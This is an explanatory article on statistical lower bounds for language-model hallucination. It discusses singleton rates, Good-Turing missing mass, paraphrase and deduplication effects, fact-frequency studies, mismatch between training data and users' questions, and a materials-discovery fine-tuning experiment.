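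The same missing mass limits both. Let ρ be the share of a model's new statements that fall outside the frontier. Under assumptions close to Kalai and Vempala's, and leaving out small terms,

expected rate of true new statements ≥ α(1−ρ) × (singleton rate − miscalibration).

For example, if a calibrated model has a singleton rate of 0.40, half of its new statements come from the frontier, and each of those has a 30% chance of being true, then about 6% of its output is new truths and 34% is falsehoods. If all its new statements were arbitrary, falsehoods would make up about 40% of its output.

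The researchers tested this on two tasks. In the first, they gave a model a set of chemical elements, some target properties and a crystal structure without the identities of its atoms, and asked for the material's exact formula. The training data came from a November 2024 copy of the Materials Project, a public database, and the test used formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. They fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on datasets with singleton rates from 0% to 100%. With 16 attempts per material, the model found the right formula for 21.3% of the test materials at a singleton rate of 0% and 27.8% at 100%. The trend was the same for a second model, Google's gemma-3-12b-it, and for the second task, which was to find the DNA edit that produces given changes in gene activity.

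These materials are not arbitrary facts. When the model received only the list of elements, its success rate at the highest singleton rate fell from 27.8% to 13.9%, so the properties and structure had helped it identify the true formula. In a separate test on unseen materials from the 2024 copy, both true and false new formulas became more common as the singleton rate rose, as the theory predicts.

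The experiments are weaker evidence about the singleton rate. A singleton was a set of elements that appeared once in training, and several materials can share the same elements. The researchers also chose the rates by hand, so the Good–Turing link between singletons and missing mass need not hold. A dataset with more singletons normally covers more sets of elements, which alone could help a model. The researchers controlled for this by fixing the number of sets at 5,000 in 10,000 examples, and discovery still rose with the singleton rate. But even with no singletons in the training data, the model found 21.3% of the formulas, so most of its success must come from something else. The paper also acknowledges that α and β are hard to estimate, so the experiments test the direction of the trend and not the bounds.

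### One fact in many wordings

A program that compares text word for word will count "Ada was born on 3 May" and "Ada's birthday is May 3" as two facts seen once each, although they state the same fact. In the earlier example of 1,000 draws from 1,000 equally common birthdays, the expected singleton rate is 36.8%. If each statement uses one of five equally likely wordings, there are 5,000 possible sentences, and the expected singleton rate rises to 81.9%.

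The higher figure, about 82%, correctly estimates the share of future sentences that will be new. But more than half of those sentences will state a birthday that the training data already contain, so exact matching overstates the lower bound on errors without changing the bound itself.

Kalai and Vempala avoid the problem of paraphrase in theory by counting facts rather than sentences. Kalai and colleagues instead assume that each fact has only one wording, as when a question prescribes the format of a date. They say one may expect even more hallucinations when a fact has several wordings. That is plausible for a real model, which has to learn that two wordings mean the same thing, but a learner that recognizes paraphrases can avoid these extra errors and faces the same lower bound as it would with one wording per fact.

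Comparing meanings instead of exact words, as Das and Srivastava did in their second test, could produce the opposite error. Two sentences that give different people's birthdays may differ only in the name and date, and a program that merges them will count too few singletons.

### Copies and deduplication

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws, but much of the web consists of copies. If a memorial site republishes a newspaper obituary, the birthday in it appears twice, although only one person reported it. Like the machine-written paraphrases in the section on storage, such copies lower the count of singletons and make the estimated floor too low.

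Developers remove many duplicates before training, which can instead make the estimate too high. In the example with 1,000 draws, about 632 different birthdays appear. If a developer keeps one statement of each, every remaining fact is a singleton and the singleton rate is 100%, while the missing mass is still 36.8%. Deduplication doesn't remove any facts, so the lower bound on errors for a learner that must answer stays the same.

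Deduplication mostly targets copied pages and passages, so if two people write about the same birthday in their own words, both accounts stay in the data. A filter that removed every copy and kept every independent report would bring the data closer to what the estimate requires. No real filter is that accurate, so it's hard to tell whether the singleton rate of a deduplicated training set is too high or too low.

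Kalai and Vempala acknowledge that real training data contain duplicates and are not independent draws, but they argue that hallucination follows even in the ideal case. This is a good defence of the theorem as an explanation of why models hallucinate, but it doesn't help anyone calculate a lower bound on errors from an actual training set.

### Counting facts in real training data

Several groups have counted names or facts in the text that models learn from. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) counts mentions of 215 countries and territories in the data for OLMo-2-13B, an open model, and treats "U.S.A." and "United States" as one name. A few countries appear very often and most appear far less. This supports the assumption that names have a long-tailed distribution, but counts of names don't show how often particular facts appear. A country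 that appears thousands of times may have a minister whose birthday appears once.

Researchers usually count how often a fact appears in training text by counting how often its two names appear together. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact from a standard test set whenever both names occur in the same sentence. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) looks for both names within the same stretch of text that a model processes in training, and cites a 2018 study that found this kind of approximation quite accurate. Kandpal and colleagues counted whole documents that contain both names. A narrower window should produce fewer false matches, but it misses facts whose names are further apart.

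Approximate counts of how often a fact appears in training text are good enough to relate frequency to recall. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) approximates the frequency of each fact in a multilingual test set and finds that models recall common facts more reliably, a pattern that emerges early in pretraining. An easier method is to assume that whatever is rare in a database is also rare in text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tests this assumption by comparing how often the same entities appear in Wikidata and in Dolma, a public training set, and finds a correlation of only 0.29 between the logarithms of the counts.

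No one appears to have published a singleton rate for a whole pretraining dataset. The studies above start from lists of known facts, which leave out the facts most likely to appear once, such as details of lunches and meeting notes. A better method would be to pick 1,000 statements of arbitrary facts at random from the dataset, search the rest of it for each one, and use the share without a match as the estimated singleton rate. If the search made no errors, the estimate would be within about 3 percentage points of the true rate, with 95% confidence.

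Finding every mention of a fact is hard, and missed mentions inflate the measured singleton rate. If the true rate is 20% and the search finds only one mention for a tenth of the remaining facts, the measured rate is 28%. Tools exist that count names in public training sets, but a researcher would also need a program that recognizes a fact in any wording, and would have to decide which matches are copies.

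### The questions people ask

Even a perfect count would give an average over the training distribution, and people may ask about different things from those that text mentions. Suppose 90% of factual statements in text concern common facts, such as capital cities, and 10% concern rare ones, such as the birthdays of private individuals. If the unseen share is 1% for common facts and 60% for rare ones, the overall unseen share is

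0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 60% = 6.9%.

If half of users' questions concern rare facts, it rises to

0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%.

For a model that must answer, the minimum error rate is more than four times as high, though neither the model nor its training data has changed. The minimum can also be lower. If only 1% of questions concern rare facts, the unseen share is 1.6%.

Kalai and colleagues call it unrealistic to assume that training examples and users' questions come from the same distribution, but say that error rates may be even higher when the assumption fails. This is true if users ask about rarer facts than those typically found in the training text, but the 1.6% figure shows that it isn't true in general.

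A developer who knows what kinds of questions people ask can correct for the difference between those questions and the training text by calculating a singleton rate for each kind of fact and weighting it by the share of questions about that kind. The correction assumes that within each kind, users ask about facts in proportion to how often the text mentions them. The corrected estimate would still be too low if people mainly turn to a model for facts they couldn't find elsewhere.

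For the theorem with questions and abstention, the developer also has to reweight the miscalibration. Suppose it averages 0.02 and all of it comes from rare facts. Since those make up a tenth of the training distribution, the miscalibration within them is 0.2. If half of the questions concern rare facts, the average becomes 0.10. Without the smaller terms, the lower bound on the error rate then rises from 4.9% to 20.5%. Subtracting the original 0.02 would wrongly give 28.5%.

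The materials experiment shows how a distribution shift can break the link with singletons. Of the test materials from the 2025 database, 72.3% combined elements in ways absent from training. On this test, 98–99% of the model's answers were new formulas at every singleton rate. A higher singleton rate could hardly increase that share, but it did make more of the new formulas correct. The paper states that its bound applies only to the distribution the training data came from.

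The wording of a prompt also affects whether a model hallucinates. Kalai and Vempala note that hallucination can be unnecessary when the prompt contains the relevant facts. They also give the example of a prompt that begins to list the names of "The 15 Elves of San Salami". No true completion exists, so a model that must supply names is wrong every time, however much text it was trained on.

The theorem also assumes that the world doesn't change. Training data collected through June can't contain what anyone ate in July, so the missing mass for questions about July's lunches is 100%, regardless of the singleton rate for June.
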